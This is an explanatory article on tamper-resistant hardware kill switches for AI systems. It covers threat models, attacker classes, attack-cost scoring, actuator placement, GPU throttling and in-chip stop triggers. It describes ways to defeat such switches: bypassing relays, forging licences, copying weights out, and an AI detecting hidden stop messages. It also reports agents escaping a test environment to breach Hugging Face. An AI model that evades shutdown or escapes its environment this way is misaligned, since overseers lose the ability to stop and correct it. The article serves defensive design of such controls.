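# Tamper-resistant hardware kill switches for AI systems: threat model, sensing and resistance to attack

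## What is a hardware kill switch for an AI system, and why must it resist tampering?

A hardware kill switch for an AI system is a physical device that stops the computer running an AI model. It acts on an outside order, or on its own when its sensors detect signs of interference, and it should work even if the computer's software has failed or come under hostile control. Ordinary servers already have several off switches, but this one must also resist tampering because somebody may badly want to disable it: an operator who loses money with every idle hour, a thief, a foreign government, or the AI system itself, through whatever software it controls.

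Politicians and the press use the term more broadly. The Korea Times article *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) uses it for any ability to halt an AI system that has malfunctioned or gone out of control. Most of what people propose under that name is software.

### From the mains to the model

The AI host is the server that runs the model, including its processors, accelerators, memory, power supply and network links. Accelerators are the chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), that do nearly all the model's arithmetic. The server board also carries a small separate computer, the board management controller, which controls power, fans and firmware (the low-level programs stored in the hardware). It keeps working while the main processor is off, so that staff can restart the server remotely.

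Electricity reaches the model in stages, and a device could intervene at each of them:

- The building. Mains power passes through transformers and switchgear, with batteries that bridge an outage until generators start. A breaker here can stop every machine in the hall, but only if it sits after the batteries and generators. Opening the one on the mains side just starts the backup.
- The rack. A power strip with remotely controlled outlets can feed each server. AI servers usually have several power supplies on separate feeds, and a switch has to cut all of them.
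- The server's power supplies. These turn alternating current into direct current, and a control signal can turn the main output off. A small standby output stays live for the board management controller.
- The board. Voltage regulators beside each accelerator bring the supply down to roughly one volt, and disabling them stops that chip alone. So does the chip's reset line, a wire that holds it in its starting state for as long as the signal lasts.
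- The accelerator. A gate in the silicon could block the clock signal that paces every operation. The chip also has to load firmware before it can work, and that firmware could refuse to go on without a valid permission.
- The model's data. The weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, travel from storage into the accelerators' memory. If the operator encrypts them in storage, withholding the key prevents a restart, though it does nothing to a copy already in memory. Large models run across many accelerators, so cutting the links between the chips stalls them too.
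- The software. The operating system can end the process that runs the model, with no special device at all.

Switches near the mains are simple, and a data centre can add them to equipment it already owns, but anyone with a spare cable can bypass them. Only the chip's maker can put a gate inside the accelerator, but such a gate is much harder to bypass because the attacker would have to alter or replace the chip.

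A kill switch at any position on this path stops only its own host, while stopping a model means finding and stopping every host that has a copy. Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, pointed out that companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest AI systems run across many, so there is no single plug to pull. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that somebody would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

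### The parts of a module

The protected device, or module, has four parts. Its sensors measure the state of the housing, the supply voltage, the temperature and perhaps the host's computing load. Its decision logic, a small processor or a fixed circuit, uses the readings and any orders to determine whether to stop the machine. The key store holds the cryptographic keys the module uses to verify orders and prove its identity. The actuator, such as a power relay, a reset line or a gate inside the chip, stops the machine.

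Anyone could send a stop order over the network, so the real sender signs it by attaching a number that only the holder of a particular private key can compute. The decision logic checks that signature against the matching public key in the key store. The public key needn't be secret, but an attacker must not be able to replace it. If the signature is valid, the logic drives the actuator. A dead man's switch instead stops the machine unless it keeps receiving a licence, which is a signed and limited permission to continue. A nonce, a number used once, ties each licence to one request so that nobody can reuse an old one.

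An attacker can bypass the module through any of its parts. They might blind the sensors, change the logic, or copy the keys and forge licences. The actuator is harder to protect. A strong housing can enclose the sensors, logic and keys, but the relay or reset line often lies outside it, at the end of a wire. Once someone has bridged the relay, the module can't shut the system down, even if its other parts work perfectly.

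### Four words for tampering, and one to avoid

Engineers separate four kinds of protection, all of them familiar from outside computing:

- Tamper resistance makes physical interference slow, costly or difficult. Electrical fittings in public buildings often have screws that no common screwdriver turns.
- Tamper evidence leaves a lasting sign that interference has taken place, as the foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle does.
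- Tamper detection senses interference while it happens. Burglar alarms often have spare wires in their cables for this, and cutting the cable sets off the alarm.
- Tamper response is whatever the device does on detection. Some cash boxes spray dye over the banknotes when a robber forces the lid.

These protections can't replace one another. A broken seal on a server helps only if an inspector checks it, which may take months if the server is far from the inspector's office. Similarly, a detector that only raises an alarm doesn't help if nobody responds.

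Protected electronics usually respond to tampering with zeroisation, which means rapidly erasing secret keys so that an attacker cannot recover them. The practice is older than digital computers. Operators of mechanical cipher machines set every wheel to one fixed position, and some machines had a lever that did this in a single movement. An electronic device can erase a typical 32-byte key almost at once, making all the data encrypted under that key unreadable, however much there is. Some devices can do this even after losing their normal power supply. The main technical problem is leftover copies, since software and flash memory can both keep a key in places the designer forgot.

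Erasing the keys in a kill switch's module does not stop a host that is already running a model, unless the design makes the host depend on something that only those keys can produce.

The term "tamper-proof" is best avoided, because somebody with enough knowledge, equipment and time can open any device. A claim of tamper resistance is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker. Safe makers accepted this long ago. In the United States, a TL-30 rating means that a burglary safe's door withstood 30 minutes of working time by testers using a specified set of tools. The rating doesn't guarantee that the door would hold for longer, or that the safe would resist thieves who can carry it away.

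A comparable claim for a module would state how much time, money and equipment the attacker has, how many units they can practise on, and whether a guard is in the room. The number of units matters because attackers can reuse what they learn. Suppose, for illustration, that working out an attack costs $200,000 and each repetition costs $1,000. Attacking a single host then costs $201,000, which may be more than the host is worth to the attacker, but attacking a thousand hosts with the same weakness costs only $1,200 per host. A designer can raise the cost per host by giving every module its own keys, so that opening one yields nothing usable on the next.

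### The case for hardware

A software stop works only while an operating system runs it, passes on its messages and gives it accurate readings. An AI agent or human intruder with administrator rights on that system can end the stop program, alter it or feed it false information. A hardware module with its own processor, memory and power, and its own wire to the actuator, doesn't depend on the host's operating system.

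The mechanisms now used to stop AI systems are mostly software. At OpenAI, according to Axios, one AI system monitors the written reasoning of the company's agents and alerts staff to danger. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. ITPro reported a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

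A hardware kill switch puts the stop mechanism out of the agent's reach, but it doesn't determine when to use it. Anthropic tested its own AI monitors on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. According to Axios, half of the attacks were never caught, and only 8 were caught every time. A relay would not have improved those results, because even a well-protected relay acts only when it receives an order to stop. Separation from the host is also a matter of degree. The board management controller is separate hardware, but it runs updatable firmware and usually has a network connection, so an intruder may be able to reach it as they would any other computer. A kill switch module must share less with the host than this controller does to be worth adding.

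Most of the parts for a hardware kill switch are already sold commercially. Banks buy hardware security modules, which are boxes or cards that store keys and can erase them if someone breaks into the housing. Data centres buy remotely switched power strips. Servers come with baseboard management controllers, and many have a switch that detects an open lid. Most of these products are not designed to resist the machine's own operator, who is the customer in the case of a bank's security module but may be the adversary in the case of a kill switch.

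Research groups have built prototype housings that double as a physical unclonable function, a source of secret values derived from manufacturing variations that are hard to copy. Drilling into the housing changes the secret value and so destroys the key. A licensed accelerator, a chip that would work only with valid authorisation, is further off. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed one in 2024. Axios notes that versions of the technology exist, but CNAS holds that they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. A complete module, with an actuator deep inside the accelerator and protection around all of it, seems to exist only on paper, though a company or government could have built one without publishing it.

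### Why interest rose, and what the proposed laws require

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in a keynote at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara that safety work happens mostly in software and "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware" (TechRadar, *'The models are really devious'*). He wanted to be sure that the hardware could still be shut off, though he did not claim that it couldn't, and OpenAI's proposals included real-time kill switches in AI clusters. Then, in July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models escaped a testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The breach is weaker evidence for hardware switches than its fame suggests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand, which suggests that the problem was failing to notice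 the agents more than lacking a way to stop them.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September, and two days later Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on the subject.

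None of the three is known to require hardware. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain a "technical capability" to stop inference (the running of a trained model), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. The word "hardware" occurs only in the definition of an AI system, and a company could comply with software alone. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) likewise describes the proposal as disabling or throttling technical processes "rather than a physical switch".

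When a company receives an order under the Act, it must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the recorded data on how the system behaved), so a company that chose hardware anyway would be in breach if its module erased the only key to the weights. The company must also report sabotage of a shutdown instruction as an incident within 15 days, but the Act does not require the shutdown mechanism to withstand sabotage. The Act does not count anything that happens in "structured testing" as an incident, so it is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would have qualified.

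It is less clear whether Kennedy's bill would require the switch to be a device. By his description in Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would need a kill switch, and the developer, not the government, would be responsible for using it. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, warning that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. His objection prevented passage by unanimous consent but did not defeat the bill. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September. At the end of September all of these federal bills were still pending, and any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

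California's order did not impose a kill switch either, but it gave officials until 16 November to report on whether a mandatory one was feasible. This reopened the question for Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The resulting report recommends letting the state order an immediate halt on compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Large developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This requirement comes closest to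 supporting a hardware switch, because a convincing demonstration might have to include a system that resists shutdown, but the published recommendations do not specify a device. The recommendations are not binding and, as of December 2026, still need legislation. State legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

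## Who might try to defeat the module, and what would count as defeat?

A burglary safe's rating specifies which tools its door withstood and for how many minutes. A similar claim for a kill-switch module also has to specify what counts as defeat. A safe-cracker wants the safe's contents, but most of the module's attackers want to stop it from working rather than take anything from inside it, and at least one wants to trigger it at the wrong moment.

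### Four kinds of defeat

The simplest defeat is what engineers call a failure on demand, in which the machine keeps running after someone orders it to stop or a sensor detects an intrusion. The attacker may have bypassed the actuator or stolen the private key that signs licences. In the second case the module works as designed, but it accepts any licence the attacker signs.

A stop can also come too late. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, dates the agents' activity on Hugging Face's servers to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of it to 19 July, so even a perfect switch, pressed on detection, would have come six days after the activity ended. Much shorter delays can matter too. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the host can send data out at ten gigabits per second. Copying the weights out would take about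 13 minutes, so a stop after 15 minutes would be too late to prevent it.

A false trip is a shutdown that nobody entitled to stop the machine wants. Most false trips would be accidents, but an attacker can cause one deliberately.

The hardest defeat to notice is one in which the attacker replaces the module with an imitation that passes every routine check but ignores the order to stop. Nobody finds out until they need the switch. An attacker could also detach the real module from the AI host and wire it to an idle machine, where it would accurately report that all is well. Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that hardware added after manufacture may be easier to separate from an accelerator than circuits built into it, and that a stolen key would let an attacker make false claims in the device's name. A routine check therefore has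 to establish both that the module is genuine and that it still controls the right host.

### Six attackers

The sums of money here are assumptions to give a sense of scale, except where a source is named.

The AI system on the host starts closest to the module but can't physically handle it. It can run any code its permissions allow, plus whatever it gains by breaking them, and it can keep trying for as long as the host is on. It has no money of its own, although an agent may have the operator's passwords and access to payment accounts. It has no spare modules to take apart, but if the operator runs a thousand identical hosts, a system with access to many of them could test an attack on one and use what it learns on the rest. Even a system that doesn't aim to survive might attack the module, because being stopped would interfere with finishing its task.

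The AI system needs people to do physical work. It might deceive a technician, pay a contractor or recruit an employee who agrees with it, and the attacker would then be an insider. It could also persuade the staff who decide on the stop order not to send it, which better hardware would not prevent.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face without authorisation. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's own report concluded that, without proper safeguards, agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The incident is good evidence for treating the AI as an attacker on software, but weak evidence about kill switches, because the models were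 running with reduced safeguards and the controls they got round were software. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, quoted by TechCentral.ie, said the trigger was essentially about 200 impossible test tasks. If so, the agents were trying to pass a test, not avoid a shutdown. The incident also doesn't show whether an AI could talk a technician into bypassing a relay.

A remote intruder, which may be a criminal, an intelligence service or an AI system running on somebody else's machine, attacks the same software from outside. The intruder gets in through the network, perhaps through the board management controller, and keeps access until somebody notices, which could take months. A criminal group might spend $100,000 on the attack. If the module is an ordinary commercial product, the intruder can buy one and practise on it. The intruder probably wants to steal the model or use the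 accelerators without permission, and both are easier if nobody can stop the host.

An insider with brief access may have only minutes alone with the machine, but can come back. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes how a service engineer could disable the tamper protection on a bank's security module on one visit and take its keys on the next. The banks did not see this as a problem, because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and controlled service visits closely. The insider needs perhaps a few thousand dollars, and might borrow a unit from the repair stock to practise on. Insiders often act for someone else, who pays or persuades them.

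Unlike the insider, the owner can work for months or years, set up a private laboratory, and ruin dozens of modules while learning to open the next one. The owner wants to compute without permission and can spend as much as that is worth, which for a large AI company could be hundreds of millions of dollars.

How this owner attacks the module depends heavily on whether it minds getting caught. Petrie and Aarne call an owner that does mind a "covert adversary", and they expect AI developers under domestic regulation to behave like one. Fear of whistleblowers would limit the scheme to a few trusted employees. If inspectors made random checks, the developer would have to hide the damage well or tamper with no more devices than it could plausibly report as lost. It might also look for a firmware flaw, because it could plausibly deny exploiting one. Their precedent is the Volkswagen emissions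 scandal, in which dozens of employees were involved in technical changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed. Those employees kept quiet for years, which suggests that whistleblowers are a weaker safeguard than one might hope.

Tamper evidence and inspections may be enough to deter a covert owner. An overt owner doesn't care what the inspector finds, so the only useful protection is a tamper response that disables the accelerator before the owner can get control of it.

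A state can do everything an owner can, with billions of dollars, for years, and on as many units as it wants. It may also have access to the factory. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) considers states that help design and manufacture the chips and may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. A state may want to run its own machines without permission, or to plant a hidden way to bypass the module in machines it expects others to buy. It may equally want a hidden way to switch off a rival's machines.

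An attacker who wants to trigger the switch needs the fewest resources of all. Forging a stop order is hard, but if the module stops the host whenever it senses tampering, even clumsy tampering will trigger it. A rival company or an extortionist could do this in minutes, with a few thousand dollars and one or two spare units for learning what trips the sensors. They may not even need to go near the host. Petrie lists two attacks on the surrounding system. One is to destroy every copy of the keys that sign licences, which would permanently disable all the chips that depend on them, and the other is to cut the network that delivers the licences. Someone who holds valid keys could also sign a wrongful stop order, which the module could not distinguish from a legitimate one. Petrie's remedy for stolen keys, requiring several independent parties to cooperate in signing, would help here too.

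Making the module quicker to stop on suspicion helps against the owner and the insider, but it makes the saboteur's job easier.

### Grading the attackers

Engineers have been sorting attackers by ability for decades. Anderson and Kuhn reproduce a classification that IBM engineers published in 1991:

- Class I, clever outsiders, are often very intelligent but may not know the system well, and their equipment is only moderately sophisticated. They tend to exploit an existing weakness instead of creating one.
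- Class II, knowledgeable insiders, have specialised training and experience, potential access to most of the system, and often very good instruments.
- Class III, funded organisations, can assemble teams of specialists with complementary skills, use the most advanced tools available, and recruit knowledgeable insiders.

The classes are based on the assumption that knowledge, equipment and money rise together, which was already doubtful in 1996. Anderson and Kuhn noted that students sometimes got access to professional laboratories through course projects, and that attackers on a low budget could rent time on machines that cost several million dollars. An AI system fits the scheme even less well, because it might have the knowledge of a funded organisation but lack even basic tools. The scheme also has no natural place for the saboteur, because setting off an alarm takes so little skill.

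A points system handles such mixtures better. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, scores an attack by adding up what it demands of the attacker. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) gives the European version for protected housings, which had expert endorsement but no binding force when ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published it. It covers six factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the design, units to work on, equipment, and the window of opportunity, meaning how long the attacker needs access where somebody might notice. Evaluators score each factor twice, once for working out the attack and once for repeating it on another unit from written instructions. The sum of the two places the product in a band:

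- below 14, no rating
- 14 to 15.5, resistant to attackers with Basic potential
- 16 to 24.5, Enhanced-Basic
- 25 to 34.5, Moderate
- 35 and above, High

Here is an illustrative score for an owner who breaks into a hypothetical module's housing. The points come from ENISA's scale, but the attack description is an assumption.

| Factor | Working out the attack | Repeating it on a live host |
|---|---|---|
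| Time | More than a month: 5 | Up to a day: 2 |
| Expertise | Expert: 2 | Proficient: 1 |
| Knowledge of the design | Restricted documents: 2 | Nothing further: 0 |
| Units | Two working units with test keys: 3 | The live unit: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |

The sum is 26, which is in the Moderate band, but small changes to the scenario can change the band. If the designer publishes the plans, the two points for restricted documents disappear and the module drops to Enhanced-Basic. Publication may still be worthwhile, because outsiders can then check the design for hidden weaknesses. OpenPRoT's *Threat Model*, from an open-source project for security firmware, accepts this trade-off. Its attacker profile uses the smartcard version of the scale, treats the design as public and rates only the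 signing keys as critical knowledge.

Now suppose the relay sits outside the housing. An attacker with ordinary tools might bypass it in less than an hour on the live host, after a day's preparation on one working unit. On similar assumptions, this attack scores about 12, below the lowest band. An attacker will choose the easier path, so the expensive housing adds no protection.

A guard can protect the module more than its housing or secrecy can. Under ENISA's rules, an attack path is not exploitable if breaking in takes most of a day and nobody gets more than an hour alone with the host. Anderson and Kuhn had come to much the same view, calling unsupervised access the critical question. With a kill switch, however, the attacker may be the person who employs the guards.

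The scale has limits when applied to kill switches. ENISA wrote it for devices that keep secrets, and every harm it lists is a disclosure of keys, stored data or the internal design. An attack counts as complete only when the attacker could reach an asset, so evaluators would have to define the ability to stop the host as an asset for the relay attack to count. The scale also gives the same points for time to every attack that takes more than a month of work (180 hours), so a patient owner and a state with a ten-year programme would score the same on time. Finally, the total covers one successful repetition, whereas an attacker with thousands of hosts cares mainly about what each further repetition requires.

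### What published designs try to withstand

Petrie builds his threat model around that last concern. His design, which would spread thousands of small licence-checking circuits across each accelerator, is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The main attacker he considers is a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret project with $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise, that wants to unlock chips undetected. In his "ambitious" case, the attacker is a state that possesses the chips and attacks them openly.

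Dividing one figure by the other gives $100,000 per chip, if the project spent everything on the attack. So even a fixed cost of $100 million for working out the method wouldn't protect the chips by itself. The cost has to recur on each chip, which is why Petrie wants the attacker to face thousands of separate circuits every time. The threshold also means that unlocking 500 chips would not by itself defeat the stated aim. This makes sense if the danger is a large training run on stolen hardware, but much less if a dangerous model is already running on a few servers, where a single bypass could be enough to defeat the module's purpose. A module meant for that emergency needs a stricter threat model than Petrie's, at least in how many bypasses count as defeat.

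In another respect Petrie's is broader than most, because it covers sabotage. He requires that nobody can use the circuits to block legitimate computing, secretly extract data from the chips or manipulate their results.

The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes a tamper-protected processor to check that an accelerator's work complies with agreed rules. It requires that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by very sophisticated physical tampering, unless the attempt leaves the device permanently inoperable. It sets no threshold in chips or dollars. The memo reasons that if penalties after a catastrophe come too late to matter, each rival has to be confident in advance that no other can break the rules on its own.

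That explains why the proposal requires such a strong guarantee, but not how anyone could demonstrate it. Testers can report that they failed to get in with certain tools in a certain time, but nobody can test every method a state might invent. A footnote also leaves the security of the assembly chain outside the proposal, so a state with access to the factory could get to the modules before the protection begins. And because destroying a device doesn't count as bypassing it, the requirement doesn't protect against someone who wants to destroy it.

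Petrie and Aarne develop the same family of designs but describe it in more modest terms. They ask for resistance to physical attack, backed by tamper evidence or tamper response depending on whether the adversary is covert or overt. They distinguish several settings, including domestic oversight and the verification or enforcement of a treaty, and include rare false alarms among the design goals. Their approach is a more useful basis for a module because an evaluator could check each claim against a particular opponent. No single rating would cover all of these settings, since a module that is adequate for a regulated company with regular inspections could be useless when a hostile government holds it.

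### Copies on other machines

A module stops only its own host, so an attacker can keep the model running without tampering with the module, by copying the model to another machine. Better housings, sensors and keys don't prevent this, so even a well-protected kill switch can't guarantee that the model stops.

How much copying matters depends on where the copies go. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider shutdown technically relatively straightforward while an AI system remains in data centres. If it has spread widely across personal computers, they doubt whether anyone could shut it down, and they suggest research into measures as drastic as cutting off parts of the electricity grid. Even finding the copies might be effectively impossible. The largest models can be hidden in fewer places because they need many accelerators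 working together, a constraint that doesn't apply to smaller models.

Building a module into every new accelerator would narrow the gap slowly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with integrated protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the time a manufacturer starts work, to replace those without it in the most advanced AI development. The old accelerators could still run a copied model after that.

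Copying also makes delay more serious. While the weights are only on the host, a late stop allows the model to do more in the meantime, but it still works when it comes. Once the weights have been copied elsewhere, stopping the original host achieves much less. A useful specification would therefore give a maximum time to stop and compare it with the time needed to copy the weights over the host's fastest outside connection.

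The table matches each attacker with the defeat to expect and the defences that this attacker puts to the test.

| Attacker | Most likely defeat | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| AI system on the host | The stop never comes, or comes too late | Separation from the host's software; sensors that don't rely on the host's own reports; staff procedures that withstand persuasion |
| Remote intruder | The stop never comes | Signature checks on orders, licences and firmware; protection of the signing keys |
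| Insider with brief access | The stop never comes, or an imitation takes the module's place | Supervision of visits; tamper evidence and detection; regular tests that the actuator still stops the host |
| Owner with unlimited possession | The stop never comes, or an imitation takes the module's place | Tamper response; different keys in every module; an actuator deep inside the accelerator; random inspections |
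| State that may reach the factory | The stop never comes, or comes when a rival chooses | Audits of the design; examination of sample chips; security during delivery; more than one cryptographic algorithm |
| Someone who wants to set it off | An unwanted stop | Resistance to false alarms; shared control of stop orders; backup keys; a way to restart safely |

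## How does the module stop the machine, and should silence count as an order to stop?

The actuator's location affects how quickly a host stops, what it loses and how easily its owner can bypass the module. The table compares six locations. The times are typical of ordinary equipment, except in the memory row, where the time comes from a simulation. None was measured on a working kill switch.

| Where the actuator sits | Time to take effect | What the host loses | How an owner could get round it |
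|---|---|---|---|
| Rack's power feed | Tens of milliseconds | Everything in memory, on every server in the rack | Power the rack from another circuit |
| Server's power controller | Under a second by direct signal, several seconds by network command | Everything in that server's memory | Replace the controller or its firmware |
| Reset and clock lines on the board | Microseconds | The calculation in progress, and probably the contents of the accelerator's memory | Rewire the board, which takes a skilled technician |
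| Network links | Milliseconds | Contact with other machines; local computing continues | Add another cable or a radio link |
| Memory bandwidth | About 4 to 57 microseconds | Speed, but no data | Alter the chip |
| Gates inside the accelerator | Nanoseconds to microseconds, once the order checks out | The calculation in progress; memory can survive | Alter the chip, perhaps in thousands of places |

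Cutting the power is the bluntest of these methods. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, said in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping AI in a single building or data centre could be "trivially easy". But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut a data centre's electricity fast enough, and cites two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. I don't think the two views conflict, because Vermeer's example works when the operator wants the machine off, whereas Colgan and colleagues are worried about an operator who is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A relay at the rack sits after the backup supply, so it can cut that power too, but it is in a room the operator controls, so an unwilling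 or compromised operator may be able to interfere with it.

A power cut wipes the memory, so a training run loses its work since the last saved copy, and investigators lose any evidence the memory held of what the model was doing. A gate inside the accelerator can avoid this by stopping the arithmetic while the memory stays powered and keeps refreshing its contents.

A shutdown that covers more hardware also stops more unrelated work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that unplugging a whole data centre harms other users if the centre also does important non-AI computing, so it advises against housing the two together. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, suggest looking for the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident, then finding out who controls it and how to reach them.

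Cutting the network is gentler, but it leaves the model running on the machines it already has. A natural place to make the cut is the data centre's link to the outside world, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) calls a chokepoint. The paper proposes a gateway there to record all traffic for later checks. Such a gateway could presumably also block traffic, but it would have to cover every route out. Colgan and colleagues note that a single missed path is a problem for network cuts that an authority imposes from outside.

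### Slowing the machine down

A full shutdown suits a threat that is certain and severe, according to Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. Someone who merely suspects trouble may hesitate to stop everything, so they designed circuits that slow a GPU by restricting its memory system. They simulated an Nvidia A100, a GPU for data centres, running the main calculations of a language model. The model first reads the prompt in large batches and then writes its answer piece by piece. These two phases use memory differently, so they also respond differently to each restriction:

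| Restriction | Speed lost while reading | Speed lost while writing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cache cut to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Shared cache takes eight times as long to respond | 3% | 80% |
| Shared cache sends data at one-eighth of the rate | 66% | 19% |
| Each core's local memory allows one-eighth of the accesses | 63% | 17% |

No single restriction works well on both phases, so a practical throttle would need at least two. Otherwise, an AI system that worked out which restriction was active might avoid it by reorganising its work into larger or smaller batches. Ma and Forzani argue that rewriting the software would gain little, because the programs they tested already adapt to the available hardware. However, they did not test this against an AI that was trying to evade the throttle.

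Throttling can slow a language model while doing less harm to other users. Six programs unrelated to language models, including graphics and scientific computing, slowed much less than the language model did, although restricting local memory hurt the performance of one physics-style simulation. Disabling cores slowed nearly everything. The throttles also act fast. Local-memory limits settled within about 5,000 clock cycles, or 4 microseconds. The cache-size limit took about 80,000 cycles. The paper gives this as roughly 50 milliseconds, but at its stated clock speed of 1,410 megahertz it is about 57 microseconds.

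An 80% loss of speed means a day's work takes five days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a harsher scheme from RAND in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, which would stretch the same work to a hundred days. Either slowdown could give staff time to investigate, but it would do little to prevent theft of the weights, since copying them out depends mainly on the network connection, which is far slower than even a throttled accelerator's memory. I'd therefore use throttling as an early response to a suspicion, with an actual stop as a backup.

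### Outside the accelerator or inside it

An external module is easy to add because the host already works without it, but this also makes the module easy to bypass. The attacker only has to put the machine back as it was. If the gate is part of the accelerator's own circuits, the attacker has no earlier working version to restore.

According to Petrie and Aarne, building the protection into the accelerator requires substantial help from its manufacturer, probably takes years of preparation for each type of accelerator, and does nothing for chips already sold. Deep integration also makes the design harder for outsiders to audit.

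Petrie and Aarne consider an intermediate option, replacing the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to machines elsewhere in the data centre. Other companies can make this part, and it sits on the main data path, so an owner who removed it would lose the connection needed for large training runs unless they fitted an ordinary controller. Another candidate is the management module in some newer servers, which plugs in and is simple to replace. However, it isn't on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings, and the owner could probably remove a module that a regulator had swapped in.

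New firmware could arrive sooner than new hardware. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors for jobs such as chip management, and Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware might make an accelerator request permission periodically. This would keep the check inside the chip without changing its circuits. The manufacturer would have to sign the firmware, however, and the chip's existing defences were not designed to stop an owner who attacks it with laboratory equipment.

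Cryptographic pairing is another way to narrow the gap. The accelerator works only if it can communicate with one particular module, so removing the module disables the accelerator. However, attackers can target the pairing check.

### Sending an order to stop

Forzani (2026), *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, puts the decision logic and the actuator inside the GPU. When a trusted monitor outside the chip sends a trigger, the circuit disables or slows the GPU.

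The trigger is a 64-byte encrypted message that reaches the chip among ordinary data. The circuit detects it as the data passes from cache to memory, at a point that the operating system and the model can't observe. The circuit then authenticates the message with a secret key stored in the chip. A replay counter makes the circuit reject old messages, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded trigger.

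Authentication takes about 1,376 clock cycles. At the A100's clock speed, that would be about a microsecond, so nearly all the delay in an emergency would come from people and networks. The cryptographic circuit takes up less than a millionth of the chip's area.

Forzani verified the design in RTL, the circuit-level code from which engineers develop a chip, using two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The kill switch design accepted genuine triggers, rejected replayed ones and switched state correctly. These results show that the logic works, but they can't show how a manufactured chip would behave if somebody disturbed its voltage or opened its package.

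Delivering the trigger is harder, because it has to pass through a machine that the adversary may control, and software that recognised the message could drop it. Forzani therefore tried hiding the message in ordinary sentences, encoding its bytes in the numbers a language model uses to represent the sentences' meaning. Decoding it requires a full run of a language model. But Forzani found that statistical tests could detect the sentences because they were unlikely as English, and that the decoding program left a recognisable pattern of activity, so an AI system looking for the trigger might well find it.

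The secret key is a second weakness. The encryption method uses the same key to create a message and to check it, so anyone who extracts the key from a chip can forge triggers. Since a valid trigger toggles the switch, a forged one could presumably turn a stopped chip back on. A manufacturer would at least need to give every chip a different key.

### Making permission run out

A stop command works only if it arrives, so an attacker can defeat it by blocking messages, without breaking any cryptography or opening any housing. With a dead man's switch, the host runs only while it keeps receiving licences, so blocking them stops it.

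Petrie chose a dead man's switch because stolen or smuggled accelerators may be in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection. Nobody can reliably send them an order to stop, but their permission to run can still expire.

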